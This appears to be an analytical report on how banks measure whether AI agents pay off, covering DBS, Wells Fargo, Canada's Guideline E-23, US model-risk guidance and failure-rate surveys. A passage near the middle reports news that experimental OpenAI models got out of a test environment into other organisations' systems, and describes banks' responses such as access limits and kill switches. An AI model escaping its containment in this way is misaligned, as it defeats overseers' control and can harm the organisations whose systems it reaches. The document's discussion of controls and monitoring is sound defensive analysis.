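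Checking that the paperwork is accurate doesn't show whether the loan is a good idea. A borrower with a genuine pay slip and correct figures may still default if her employer is about to close. The bank's lending rules may also be too generous, and then an agent that follows them perfectly will still make bad loans. Some mistakes never come to light. If the agent wrongly turns down a reliable borrower, she takes her mortgage to another bank, and Wells Fargo never sees her repay it.

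The five-year delay matters only for agents that influence the decision to lend. TD's mortgage agent prepares applications, and a clerk can check that work the same day. If an agent like that saves no time, the bank gains nothing by waiting five years.

Early results are likely to overstate the value of an agent that does influence the decision, because the savings come at once and the bad loans come later. In an invented example, an agent assesses 10,000 mortgages while staff assess 10,000 similar ones. The agent saves an hour of work on each, at $40 an hour, or $400,000 in total. Over five years, 250 of the agent's borrowers default, compared with 200 of the staff's, and the bank loses $60,000 on each default. The extra 50 defaults cost $3 million, more than seven times what the agent saved.

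After one year, perhaps 20 of the staff's borrowers and 25 of the agent's have defaulted, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A review at that point would find a saving of $400,000 and no clear evidence of harm.

The bank can shorten the wait by testing the agent on old applications. It could give the agent mortgage applications from 2021 without their outcomes and check whether it would have rejected more of the eventual defaulters than the staff did. The test is limited because it covers only people who got a loan and because borrowers in 2021 faced different interest rates and house prices. But it takes weeks, and a result in 2031 would probably describe software the bank had already replaced.

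### How errors add up

Splitting a process into many steps makes each one easier to check, but it also creates more places for something to go wrong. Mousavizadeh and Ayles (2025), in *Agentic AI's generation gap*, quote an example from Jason Droege, the chief executive of the AI company Scale AI. Ten agents work on a task, and each is 85% accurate. If one error anywhere spoils the result, the share of cases that come out right is:

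*0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.197, or about 20%*

To get 95% of cases right, each of the ten agents would need an accuracy of:

*0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.9949, or about 99.5%*

Each agent could then make one mistake in about 195 cases, instead of one in seven. With 1,100 steps, the requirement is far stricter:

| Steps | Accuracy of each step | Cases with no errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 85% | 20% |
| 10 | 99.49% | 95% |
| 1,100 | 99.49% | 0.4% |
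| 1,100 | 99.995% | 95% |

The last row allows one mistake in about 21,000 attempts at each step. The calculation is too pessimistic for a real mortgage, because many applications probably skip some steps, and plenty of errors are harmless, such as a missing space in a phone number.

The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step does not change the chance of a mistake at another. This is often false, because an application that is difficult at one step tends to be difficult at others. For example, all ten agents can make mistakes on an application from a self-employed borrower with three sources of income and blurry documents.

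Suppose 80% of applications are simple and each agent handles those with 99% accuracy, while the other 20% are messy and each agent gets only 29% of them right. Each agent's average accuracy is still 85%, but the system now completes about 90% of the simple applications without an error and almost none of the messy ones. Overall, it gets 72% right instead of 20%. If the bank can recognise the messy applications early, it can give them to people and leave the rest to the agents.

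Checks after each step also help. If ten agents are each 85% accurate, their errors are independent, and the checks catch nine in ten mistakes for a person to fix, the share of correct cases rises from 20% to 86%. Reaching 95% would require catching about 97% of mistakes. The agents would make an average of 1.5 mistakes per case, so people would be busy fixing them. The checks may catch fewer mistakes than the bank expects if the checking program uses the same language model as the agent, since both may misread the same blurry pay slip.

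Bank of Singapore uses about ten agents to write memos explaining where a new client's wealth came from. Mousavizadeh and Ayles report that each memo cites its sources and that the client's banker proofreads it. If each agent were only 85% accurate, Droege's figure, about four in five memos would contain an error, and proofreading them would be laborious. The bank says a memo now takes an hour instead of ten days, so its agents are presumably much more accurate than that.

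Another solution is to use fewer agents. The investment firm Bridgewater gives the open-ended parts of a research question to agents and the fragile parts to ordinary software, according to Evident. A bank could do the same with a mortgage, using ordinary software to divide debt by income.

### Fewer agents or bigger ones?

Evident counts the AI tools that 50 large banks publicly launch. Agentic tools made up 30% of the new tools in the first quarter of 2026 and 17% in the second. Six banks launched their first agent in the second quarter, so more than half of the 50 now have at least one in production.

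The fall in the share makes the drop in agents look bigger than it was, because banks also launched over 40% more tools in total. If they launched 100 tools in the first quarter (an invented number), the figures work out like this:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All new tools | 100 | 140 |
| Agentic tools | 30 | 24 |
| Other tools | 70 | 116 |

The number of new agents fell by about a fifth, while the number of other tools rose by about two thirds. The agentic share fell mostly because the number of other tools grew.

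Evident says banks are not losing interest in agents but now want them to automate whole processes rather than parts of them, which takes longer. The Singaporean bank DBS provides some support for this. In mid-August 2026, it gave about 1,500 staff a set of agents that draft credit memos, after a pilot with 150, according to Crowdfund Insider's *DBS Rolls Out Agentic AI Tools to 1,500 Bankers* (2026). The agents can handle more than 70 tasks, but a count of launches might include them as one tool, while five small agents at another bank would count as five.

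The rival explanation is that banks are losing interest in agents. The surge in other tools fits this quite well, because a bank that found agents disappointing might well spend its money on simpler software. The six newcomers don't rule it out either, since some banks can start using agents while earlier adopters lose enthusiasm. Shafiq himself said agents are "actually not that great" at long-running tasks. Evident sells research on banks' use of AI, so it has some reason to prefer the more optimistic explanation.

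Agents could also be stuck in a queue. In June 2025, bank executives told Mousavizadeh and Ayles that risk teams were already overloaded and that connecting agents to old computer systems was the hardest part. Those problems can delay even a small agent that a bank badly wants.

Launch data from a single quarter can't show which explanation is right. Evident could learn much more by following the same projects over time. If banks are building bigger agents, the ones missing from the second quarter should appear a few quarters later and cover more steps of a process. If banks are losing interest, those projects will disappear, and their teams will shrink or move to other work. If the agents are stuck in a queue, they will be finished but waiting for approval.

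None of this would reveal how many agents banks have switched off, because Evident's count covers only launches.

### Twelve journeys at DBS

DBS is one of the banks trying to automate whole processes. It organises much of its work into what it calls journeys, which follow a customer's task from start to finish across departments. Opening an account, for example, may involve sales staff, technology, compliance and operations. In *What Markets Value*, an edited speech, the bank's finance chief, Chng (2025), says DBS calculates profit and loss by journey.

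At a results briefing in August 2026, chief executive Tan Su Shan told a reporter that DBS had no target for the value of its AI that year. She said the bank had chosen 12 big journeys for its enterprise agents and would start measuring their impact, but it had "just started", "so give us some time" (DBS, 2026).

If an agent speeds up the third step of account opening but the fifth step still takes a week, the customer waits almost as long as before. The agent will look worthless until DBS fixes the fifth step, and a bank that judged each agent separately might switch it off just before it became useful.

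But Tan didn't say how much time DBS needs, and the measures she offered in the meantime aren't much use. She said investors would ultimately see the benefits in fee income, productivity and the cost-income ratio, another name for the efficiency ratio. In the second quarter, DBS's fee income rose by 25%, led by wealth management, and net profit rose by 9%. Third-quarter profit was 5% lower than a year earlier because of weaker trading income, according to Xinhua's *Singapore's largest bank DBS Q3 net profit down 5 pct* (2026). Presumably, the fall didn't reflect any decline in the agents' performance.

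Tan also said that growth in sales of treasury products, such as currency and interest rate swaps, "demonstrates that AI is working". That may be true, since DBS uses AI to suggest trades to customers. But she added that customers trade more when markets are strong, so DBS would need to know what they would have bought without the suggestions to measure AI's effect.

### How DBS calculates S$1 billion

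DBS has a good way to measure the results of its older AI. Chng says that for each use case, the bank compared the results of a group that used AI with those of a control group that did not, a method it calls A/B testing. The other banks had no such control group, or at least did not publish one.

The method suits products like the personalised suggestions that DBS sends to customers' phones. DBS's *Making Greater Impact*, part of its 2024 annual report, says it sent more than 1.2 billion of these nudges to over 13 million customers. A bank can easily leave some customers out. Suppose it sends nudges to 900,000 customers and not to another 100,000, chosen at random. After a year, the first group has brought in an average of S$52 each and the second S$50:

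*(S$52 − S$50) × 900,000 = S$1.8 million*

This is only an estimate, even with a million customers. If the standard deviation of revenue per customer is S$200, chance could easily shift the S$2 difference by S$1.30 in either direction, so the true gain could be anywhere from about S$0.6 million to S$3 million. The test also costs the bank an expected S$200,000, because the control group receives no nudges.

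According to FCC Singapore, citing The Business Times, the comparison is between customers who were *offered* AI-driven solutions and a control group. Including everyone who got the offer, even those who ignored it, avoids the problem with BBVA's comparison of users and non-users, as long as DBS decides at random who gets it.

With this method, DBS estimated that AI brought it about S$750 million in 2024 and S$1 billion (roughly US$780 million) in 2025, including extra revenue, lower costs and avoided losses. The 2024 amount equaled about 3.4% of DBS's S$22 billion in revenue, compared with about 0.5% at TD. But descriptions of the method don't mention subtracting the cost of the AI, so the net gain may be smaller.

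The growth in DBS's gains over time is some evidence for being patient with AI tools. In an earlier year, DBS put the gain at S$175 million, made up of S$150 million in revenue and S$25 million from avoided losses and productivity. By 2023 the total was S$370 million, according to Forrester's *DBS Bank’s Billion-Dollar AI Dream*. If DBS had given up at S$175 million, it would have missed most of the benefit. However, DBS also kept adding new tools, so the total could have grown this much even if no individual tool improved. DBS's *CIO statement* reports more than 430 use cases by 2025, up from about 370 the year before.

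DBS doesn't seem to have published what share of the 430 use cases have a control group. Chng's wording implies that all of them do, though she may have been simplifying for an audience.

Agents may have contributed none of the S$1 billion. Tan said in August that the figure captured "deterministic or classic AI", which she distinguished from generative and agentic AI. In February, according to DBS's *4Q25 media transcript* (2026), she said that the bank had relied on A/B testing in the past, but that the effects of generative and agentic AI were harder to isolate because staff use them throughout their daily work. The S$1 billion is therefore one of the better-measured AI figures in banking, but it provides almost no evidence of whether agents pay off.

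Tan said double counting was another difficulty. If an adviser saves five hours worth S$500 and uses that time to win a client who brings in S$2,000, the bank might report a gain of S$2,500. But it still pays the adviser the same salary, so it has gained only S$2,000.

Nimish Panchmatia, DBS's chief data and transformation officer, warns against trying to quantify "every penny", but he also says that if a bank cannot clearly define the value of an improvement, "then that value does not exist" (Global Finance, *DBS’s Nimish Panchmatia*, 2025). By that standard, DBS can't yet credit its agents with any value.

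An agent is harder to test than a nudge, but DBS could do it. When it extended the credit memo agents from 150 staff to roughly 1,500, it could have given them to randomly chosen teams first and compared how long teams with and without them took per memo. That is much harder now that all of those staff have the agents. The bank will have another chance with its customer chatbot. In July, DBS (2026) announced that from the fourth quarter the chatbot would complete tasks such as replacing cards and requesting fee waivers. DBS could give the new version to a random nine in ten customers and would know within weeks whether the others phoned more often.

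### Stopping a good agent or keeping a bad one

A bank that reviews its agents can mistakenly switch off one that would have paid for itself or keep one that never will. Which mistake is more likely depends mostly on whether the benefits or the harm show up first.

| Task | Benefits appear | Harm appears | Likelier mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handling fee waivers | Within weeks | Within weeks | Neither, with a comparison group |
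| Approving mortgages | Within weeks | After years | Keeping a bad agent |
| Preventing rare, very large frauds | After years | Within weeks, as false alarms | Stopping a good agent |
| Automating a whole journey | When the last steps are ready | From the start, as costs | Stopping a good agent |

Shafiq's five years and Tan's request for time involve opposite risks. An early review could undervalue DBS's journeys, because the bank may see their costs before their benefits. At Wells Fargo, the time saved on mortgages would show up before the defaults, so an early review could overstate the gains.

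It is harder for a bank to discover that it stopped a good agent than that it kept a bad one. An agent that has been switched off produces no more results, so nobody can show what it would have earned. A bad agent that keeps running continues to produce evidence of its poor performance, though someone has to look at it.

Waiting also costs a bank much less for some agents than for others. The invented fee-complaint agent loses $50,000 a year, so the bank would normally switch it off. But suppose its engineers think they can improve it within a year, after which it would make $110,000 a year for five years, or $550,000 in total. Waiting is worth the $50,000 if the chance of success is better than about 9%. The bank should be wary of waiting another year each time, though, because the engineers will usually have another improvement to propose.

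With the mortgage agent, waiting a year could lead to $3 million of extra defaults, and switching the agent off wouldn't undo the loans it had already approved. The bank could limit the damage by giving the agent only 1,000 mortgages. But after five years it would be comparing about 25 defaults with 20, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The bank would learn very little about defaults from such a small trial, so the test on old applications is far more useful.

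For slow projects like DBS's 12 journeys, the bank can decide in advance what should improve first and by when. Within a few months, for instance, the credit memo agents should reduce the hours staff spend on each memo, and managers should have to rewrite less of each draft as the agents improve. Loan quality will take years to judge, but if the agents save no time and their drafts are no better than the old ones, DBS has no reason to wait for data on loan defaults before switching them off.

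## Supervisors' rules and safety limits on banks' agents

A bank may have to remove an agent that saves plenty of time if the agent makes too many mistakes or breaks a law. Mila (2026), a Quebec AI institute, met in March with people from about 15 financial institutions, including TD. It reports that launching AI features without enough legal review often leads to "costly removal or rework". When a bank removes an agent, outsiders can't tell whether the agent was unsafe, unlawful or just unprofitable.

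### Canada's Guideline E-23

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) supervises Canada's banks. Its *Guideline E-23* sets out how it expects them to manage model risk, meaning how they list, test, monitor and retire the models they rely on. OSFI released the guideline in September 2025, and it takes effect on 1 May 2027. Until then, a 2017 version applies, according to the law firm DWW (2026). The new guideline was therefore not yet in force when Bouchard said in October 2026 that banks were turning things off.

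OSFI's *Guideline E-23* never mentions AI agents, but it almost certainly covers them. It defines a model as an application of assumptions or statistical techniques, "including AI/ML methods", that processes input data to generate results. An agent that reads a complaint and drafts a reply fits that definition. In a letter published with the guideline, OSFI responds to complaints that the definition is too broad by saying the breadth is deliberate. It also declined to give a blanket exemption to simple uses of ChatGPT, such as summarising documents, and left banks to judge how risky each use is. OSFI's July 2026 bulletin, *Generative and Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, referred banks to E-23 for managing the risks of AI models.

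It is less clear what counts as one model. JPMorgan's Ask David has a supervisor agent and three specialist agents, so a Canadian bank with a similar tool might list one model or four.

### One agent, from inventory to retirement

Suppose the bank with the invented fee-complaint agent is Canadian and follows E-23:

1. The bank adds the agent to its inventory. It records who owns the agent, what data it uses, which uses the bank has approved and which other models it depends on, including a supplier's language model.
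2. It rates the agent's risk before counting controls such as clerks' checks. The sums are small, since refunding $45 on all 60,000 complaints would cost $2.7 million a year, but mistakes could harm customers, so the bank might choose "medium". It would probably give a higher rating to an agent that could pay refunds by itself, because autonomy is one of the factors OSFI lists.
3. Someone who didn't build the agent reviews it, perhaps by giving it 1,000 old complaints with known answers. An official or committee then decides whether it can go into production.
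4. The bank monitors the agent against a threshold, such as clerks rejecting no more than 5% of drafts. If the supplier updates the language model and rejections rise from 200 to 450 in a month of 5,000 complaints, the agent has crossed the threshold and the bank reviews it again.
5. If the agent is no longer fit for its purpose, the bank modifies, replaces or retires it. Before retiring it, the bank warns everyone who relies on it. It keeps the old version for a set period as a fallback and watches for effects on other systems.

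The review in step 3 has to cover an agent's actions as well as its final answers. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for IT auditing and risk management, told Daly that auditors must test an agent's whole sequence of actions, including unexpected ones. He would also reassess the controls when a bank changes an agent's instructions or gives it a broader mandate.

The fee agent could pass all these steps and still lose $50,000 a year. Its 600 extra errors affect only 1% of complaints, and a reviewer might well accept that error rate when the refund at stake is $45. Nobody in this process has to compare the clerks' time with the computing bill. OSFI expects the bank to record at least 17 items for a model with more than negligible risk, but cost and benefit are not among them.

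Two passages in E-23 come close to a test of value. OSFI says banks should deploy models only when they "meaningfully contribute" to decisions, risk assessment or business purposes. An agent that helps clerks answer complaints arguably meets that standard even if it costs more than it saves. OSFI also lists "cost–benefit considerations" as a possible reason for retiring a model, so a bank may retire an agent that loses money but doesn't have to.

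A profitable agent can still fail a review. Suppose the fee agent makes $110,000 a year but wrongly rejects complaints from customers who write in poor English. Each wrong rejection saves the bank $45, which makes its accounts look better. A reviewer following E-23 should object, because OSFI tells banks to consider whether AI models could lead to biased outcomes.

Often, though, an unsound agent is also a poor investment. One possible reason OSFI gives for retiring a model is "excessive overrides", meaning staff reject its output too often. When a clerk rejects one of the fee agent's drafts, she has spent 5 minutes checking it and may need another 12 to handle the complaint herself.

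### Could E-23 explain what Bouchard saw?

E-23 may indirectly lead banks to switch off agents that earn too little, because banks have to pay people to review and document them. If that work costs $60,000 a year for an agent that otherwise makes $40,000 (both figures invented), the bank should retire the agent even if it works perfectly. Respondents told OSFI that some institutions have hundreds of models and that validating them all would be onerous. OSFI expects banks to review riskier models more often and more thoroughly, but it did not set a schedule.

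OSFI also reports that many institutions had begun preparing before it published the final version. A bank listing its models could easily find tools that hardly anyone uses and turn them off instead of documenting them. This could explain some of what Bouchard saw, but it is only a guess.

The guideline may eventually make his claim easier to check. Banks have to keep retired models in the inventory for a reasonable period, so from May 2027 OSFI should be able to see which agents each bank has retired, at least among those with more than negligible risk. The public probably won't see these lists, and a bank that meets only the minimum wouldn't have to record why it retired an agent.

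### American guidance leaves agents out

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other American agencies replaced their model risk guidance from 2011. A footnote in the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should still use their general risk management to choose controls for these tools.

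The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, such as Wells Fargo and BNY, and it is not binding even for the models it covers. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, says that banks will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow the guidance. Supervisors can still act if poor management of model risk leads to unsafe practices or violations of the law.

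Under the exclusion, the guidance covers a statistical model that an American bank uses to estimate whether a borrower will default, but not an agent that reads the borrower's pay slips and supplies her income to the model. The bank still can't ignore the agent completely, because a mistake about her income could make the estimate wrong, and the guidance treats the quality of a model's inputs as part of the model's risk. TD and BMO also own American banks, so they could have an agent that belongs in a Canadian inventory but falls outside the American guidance.

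In April, the OCC said the agencies would soon ask for information about banks' use of AI, including agents. On 9 July, *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026), by the consultancy Charles River Associates, still described this request as planned. The Daily Record (2026) notes that such a request does not impose new rules.

Regulators have a reason to hesitate before issuing formal guidance on AI. The technology is moving so fast that the guidance could soon be out of date, according to Reuters' *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*. The article quotes Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, as saying the agencies should assess whether their guidance is "fit for the future". Meanwhile, banks have to sort out many questions about agents on their own, according to American Banker.

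### Tighter limits after incidents elsewhere

Some American banks are restricting their own agents without waiting for new rules. Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (23 November 2026) reported that several large and mid-sized banks were doing so in response to incidents in which experimental OpenAI models got out of a test environment and into the systems of other organisations, including the AI company Hugging Face. The News International's *S banks go on the defensive for tighter controls against AI agents* (2026), which summarises the Reuters report, says that no bank has been affected so far.

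Four unnamed banking and industry sources told Reuters that banks were limiting what their agents can access, for example by separating them from critical systems. One said banks were also limiting how long agents can work and were preparing backup plans in case they have to shut one down. This is better evidence than Bouchard's remark because several people described similar measures, but it is hard to check, and some of the industry sources may sell security products.

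Naresh Raheja, a risk specialist who used to work at the OCC, said banks were putting much more emphasis on monitoring agents after launch, because agents can behave in ways that testing did not reveal.

These banks are narrowing what their agents may do, and the reports don't mention any agent that a bank has permanently switched off. But banks are preparing for that possibility. The News International reports that they are testing backup processes for loan processing, fraud detection and financial-crime reviews, and reviewing "kill switches" that disconnect a malfunctioning agent from other systems.

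Many banks may not have a kill switch for their AI models, according to American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting*, published in June. Computer Weekly reports that DBS has kill switches for its agents. But even large banks are still working out how to control agents, and JPMorgan Chase told the Financial Stability Board that many practices for governing them "remain nascent".

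OSFI recommended similar precautions in its July bulletin. Banks would give each agent its own identity, as BNY does, and only the access it needs. They would also require human approval for high-impact actions and keep manual fallbacks for work that depends on AI. OSFI says banks "can consider" these measures, so a bank could reasonably use fewer of them for a low-risk agent.

### Bans on customers' own agents

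Like large American banks, Canadian banks restrict customers' own agents. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* on 22 October that unvetted agents were getting into American bank accounts. Six days later, RBC confirmed that it had decided to block such agents from online banking, according to The Canadian Press' *Some Canadian banks blocking personal AI agents amid security concerns* (2026). BMO said it didn't allow AI agents to access its digital properties or carry out transactions.

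These bans are separate from the tightening oversight described in The Logic's article, though they came within about a week of it. RBC can ban a customer's assistant while expanding its own agents. Andrew Shikiar, who runs the authentication standards group FIDO Alliance, told Daly that banks were right to limit outside agents as long as they had no way to verify the agents' identity and what the agents were authorised to do. If that problem is solved, banks might allow outside agents again, regardless of what they earn from their own.

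### What safety costs

Controls usually lower an agent's return. The consultancy Deloitte warns that putting a person at every step of an agent's work could "negate efficiency gains". The fee agent's $110,000 profit, for example, depends on clerks checking only one draft in five.

Mila estimates that automating repetitive junior tasks can save 30% to 40% of the time they take, or 18 to 24 minutes on a one-hour task. If the estimate leaves out checking, a 20-minute review would use up most of that saving or exceed it.

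A bank can often make an agent safer without spending more by choosing what to check. Suppose one fee complaint in ten is about more than $100. Clerks could check all 6,000 drafts for those complaints and a random tenth of the other 54,000. These 11,400 checks a year would cost $38,000, slightly less than the $40,000 for checking one draft in five, and a person would see every large refund.

The bank could also have a second language model check the drafts. Mila reports that this can roughly double or triple the response time. The delay hardly matters for a letter that goes out the next day, but it would be a serious problem for a bot that answers the phone.

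The News International reports that banks are capping how much work an agent can do, which saves money and limits the damage if something goes wrong.

A control that prevents rare disasters is much harder to judge. Suppose an agent makes $110,000 a year but has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 million loss. A control that costs $60,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.1%.

| Invented agent, dollars a year | Without the control | With the control |
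|---|---|---|
| Net value in a year with no disaster | 110,000 | 50,000 |
| Expected loss from a disaster | −100,000 | −10,000 |
| **Expected net value** | **10,000** | **40,000** |

The safer agent is worth more on average, but in about 99 years out of 100 it would look $60,000 worse in the bank's accounts. A bank that switches off agents with poor measured results could therefore keep the dangerous version and reject the safe one.

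However, the 1% is a guess, and the result depends on it. If the control always removes nine tenths of the risk, it pays for itself only when the yearly chance of a disaster is above about 0.67%. Few banks could tell from experience whether the chance is 0.5% or 1%, so a cautious safety team could justify almost any control by choosing a slightly higher number. It seems better to decide first how much risk is acceptable, then compare the returns of the agents that stay within that limit.

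The manual fallback that OSFI suggests is another cost, because the bank needs people who can still do the agent's work. Clerks who handle a random tenth of fee complaints as a comparison group would stay in practice, so the same group could help the bank measure the agent's results and provide a fallback. For the version of the agent that makes $110,000 a year, the group would cost between $11,000 and $26,000, depending on how much of the agent's running cost falls when it handles fewer cases. The clerks couldn't take over all 60,000 complaints overnight, but they could train others, which would make it cheaper to switch the agent off for any reason.

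## Surveys and forecasts of failed agent projects

Several research firms have published figures on how often companies' AI projects fail. The most famous is a forecast that companies will cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027. Another figure is that only about 5% of company AI pilots produce a measurable profit. Neither figure counts agents in production, so neither shows that banks are switching off a lot of agents, although both make it sound likely.

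### Cancelled projects

The forecast comes from a June press release by Gartner (2025), which says companies will cancel projects because of "escalating costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls". Inadequate risk controls have little to do with results, so even if the forecast is right, the share of projects that end because they show no measurable result will be lower than the headline number.

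The press release includes one poll, from January 2025, in which Gartner asked 3,412 people at a webinar how much their organisations had invested in agentic AI. Of these, 19% said they had made significant investments, 42% conservative ones and 8% none, while 31% were waiting or unsure. It isn't possible to calculate a cancellation rate from these answers. Gartner doesn't explain how it arrived at 40%, so the forecast is best treated as its analysts' judgement.

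Forecasters had some reason to be pessimistic. Gartner estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI offered real agents, and that many others were relabelling chatbots and older automation software. A bank that bought a relabelled chatbot and then gave up on it might report this as a cancelled agent project.

Gartner doesn't define a cancelled project either. The term might include a pilot that ends on schedule after showing the bank that the idea isn't worth pursuing, or a project that the bank merges into a bigger one.

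It is also unclear which projects the 40% refers to. Suppose companies had 1,000 agent projects in June 2025 and start another 4,000 by the end of 2027. If they cancel 500 of the old ones and 600 of the new ones by then, the forecast would be right about the projects that existed when Gartner made it, since 50% of those were cancelled, but wrong about all 5,000, of which only 22% were.

Gartner's forecast still has a year to run, and growth in the use of agents doesn't refute it, because a company can cancel four pilots and expand a fifth. In *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues (2026) found that 40% of respondents from large companies said their employers were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. Gartner also predicted that a third of business software applications would include agents by 2028.

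The McKinsey survey also allows a rare comparison of forecasts about AI with what happened. In 2025, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their organisation's workforce within a year. In 2026, only 14% said it had. The pattern was the same among the 552 people who answered both surveys. Respondents were forecasting one year ahead for their own organisations, whereas Gartner's forecast covered two and a half years and all organisations.

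### Measurable profit

The 5% figure comes from *The GenAI Divide*, a July 2025 report by Project NANDA, a research group at the MIT Media Lab. The report covers generative AI in general rather than agents, and it states its main finding in two ways. Its summary says that 95% of *organisations* are getting no return. Another passage, quoted in Virtualization Review's *MIT Report Finds Most AI Business Investments Fail, Reveals 'GenAI Divide'* (2025), says that 5% of *pilots* are extracting "millions in value" and the vast majority have no measurable effect on profit and loss.

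These are very different claims. If a company runs 20 pilots and each has an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is:

*1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%*

Most companies with that many pilots would then have a success, and the claim that 95% of organisations get nothing would be badly wrong.

The definition of success is also odd because it doesn't account for results between nothing measurable and millions of dollars, such as the $110,000 a year that one version of the fee-complaint agent makes. Some companies may also never have measured their pilots properly.

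The sample was small. According to AINews, the researchers reviewed more than 300 publicly announced AI projects, conducted 52 structured interviews and surveyed 153 senior leaders. NotLtd's *MIT report* instead lists 150 interviews and 350 employees. If the 5% came from 52 organisations, it would represent two or three of them. Even if the sample were random, three successes out of 52 would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1% to 16%.

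The 95% figure also covers only official AI projects. Fortune (2025) reports that workers at more than 90% of companies use personal chatbot accounts for their jobs, while only 40% of companies pay for official subscriptions. Any gains from personal accounts don't count as a return on the company's investment. Personal accounts can also distort a comparison group. If clerks working "without AI" paste complaints into their own chatbots, the bank may correctly measure what its official agent adds, but it will underestimate how much AI helps overall.

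The research is old for this field. TD had no agents until 2026, and a pilot that failed with early-2025 language models might well succeed with today's.

McKinsey's survey is newer and larger, with 1,719 respondents from many industries in May and June 2026. Of these, 37% attributed at least some of their organisation's earnings before interest and taxes (EBIT), a measure of operating profit, to AI. McKinsey calls this essentially unchanged from a year earlier, when its *The State of AI in 2025* (2025) reported 39%. EBIT is an awkward measure for a bank because interest is a large part of both its income and its costs.

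The 37% is much higher than MIT's 5% partly because it includes any company that credits AI with even one dollar of profit. McKinsey also has a stricter category, "high performers", for the 6% of respondents who attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI and say its value has been significant. This group met different criteria from MIT's 5%, so the similar percentages don't confirm each other. TD wouldn't qualify as a high performer, because its AI value for fiscal 2026 was at most about 1.5% of its profit.

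High performers are also twice as likely as others to say they have a defined process for measuring AI's impact. Measurement may help them succeed by showing which tools to drop, or it may only help them notice their success. A company that doesn't measure AI's impact has no basis for crediting AI with any profit it produces.

American Banker's *Pressure, FOMO* reports that the consultancy Accenture found only 8% of banks to be "front-runners" with a strong return on AI. This number probably comes from *The front-runners’ guide to scaling AI* (Ramani, Roussiere and Guan, 2025). Accenture surveyed executives at 1,998 large companies in nine industries in mid-2024 and classed 8% of the banks as front-runners. Ghatak reports in *Only 10% of APAC banks are AI-ready, finds Accenture report* that 93 Asia-Pacific banks took part, so the 10% in that headline is about nine banks.

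Accenture chose its front-runners by scoring companies on ten capabilities, such as data management and staff skills, and picking the high scorers that had also rolled out several major generative AI projects. Returns weren't a criterion, so a bank could make the list while losing money, or miss it despite having one very profitable tool. In the same survey, 29% of banks had fully rolled out generative AI for fraud management, so at least 21% of banks had done so without being front-runners.

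Accenture found that revenue at the largest front-runners grew 7 percentage points faster in 2023 than at companies still experimenting with AI. But 2023 was the first full year after ChatGPT's release, so generative AI can hardly explain much of the difference. Fast-growing companies may have more money to spend on AI. Ramani and colleagues acknowledge that showing cause and effect would take more research.

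In a newer Accenture survey that asked about value directly, 20% of bank leaders said they were seeing widespread, sustained value from AI, Banking Dive reports. Accenture surveyed 212 executives in retail banking and 110 in capital markets, across 20 countries, between April and June. The earlier 8% figure is a classification of banks, while the 20% reflects executives' opinions, so the difference doesn't show progress.

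Mike Abbott, who leads Accenture's banking work, told Banking Dive that banks weren't yet very worried about getting a return on AI, and that he expected returns to "take center stage next year". If he is right, Bouchard's account of banks already turning things off may be premature, or may describe only a few banks.

In Grant Thornton's *Banking insights* (2026), 62% of banks report greater efficiency from AI. But PwC found that 60% of chief executives in Canadian financial services saw little or no effect on costs, and 73% saw little or no effect on revenue. The surveys had different respondents, but the same bank could see both results if it still pays for the hours its staff save.

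### Pilots and published returns

In July 2026, Reuters reported that 51% of banks were piloting AI agents. PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026), which summarises the Reuters article, attributes the figure to a KPMG survey. That survey, *AI Quarterly Pulse Survey* (2026), shows that another 39% of banks had already deployed agents and 10% were exploring the idea.

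KPMG surveyed 204 American business leaders at organisations with at least $1 billion in revenue, but it doesn't say how many worked at banks. If 50 did, the true share of banks running pilots could be between about 37% and 65%. KPMG also reports that employee adoption of agents rose from 23% to 56% in a single quarter, which suggests that the numbers are unstable. It seems more likely that different people answered, or understood the question differently, than that adoption more than doubled in three months.

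The share of banks deploying agents barely changed, from 40% in the last quarter of 2025 (KPMG, 2026) to 39% in the second quarter of 2026. Banks may still have switched off some agents in that time, because a bank that switched off three of its ten would still count as deploying them.

In KPMG's survey, only 31% of respondents said the operating costs of their AI were fully visible. A bank that doesn't know what an agent costs can't calculate the agent's net value, so it could easily keep one that loses money.

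Evident relies on what banks publish rather than surveying them. Chouiekh reports that 12 of the 50 banks in Evident's index disclose realised or projected returns from AI, up from eight a year earlier. Three of the five Canadian banks in the index do so, compared with nine of the other 45.

This count includes both banks that have only a target, like RBC, and banks that report money already earned. If all four newcomers published only targets, the number of banks reporting results would not have changed.

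The other 38 banks haven't necessarily had poor returns. BNY says it is getting a return on AI but chooses not to publish the amount. But a bank with poor results has a reason to keep quiet, so the 12 are probably not typical.

### Why the figures don't combine

Multiplying the 51% of banks that are piloting agents by the 40% of projects that fail does not give the share of banks that will shut down an agent, because the first figure is a percentage of banks and the second is a percentage of projects.

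| Source | Figure | What it is a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Gartner | Over 40% cancelled by the end of 2027 | Agentic AI projects in all industries |
| MIT NANDA | 5% with a return | Pilots or organisations, depending on the passage |
| Tinkoff and colleagues | 37% with any effect on EBIT | Survey respondents in all industries |
| Ramani and colleagues | 8% front-runners | Large banks with an AI strategy |
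| Banking Dive | 20% with widespread value | Bank executives |
| KPMG | 51% piloting agents | American banks |
| Chouiekh | 24% disclosing returns or targets | 50 large banks |

Suppose ten banks have 100 agent projects between them and cancel 41. Gartner's forecast would be correct for this group, but the share of banks that cancelled a project could be anywhere from 10%, if one large bank cancelled all 41, to 100%, if every bank cancelled at least one.

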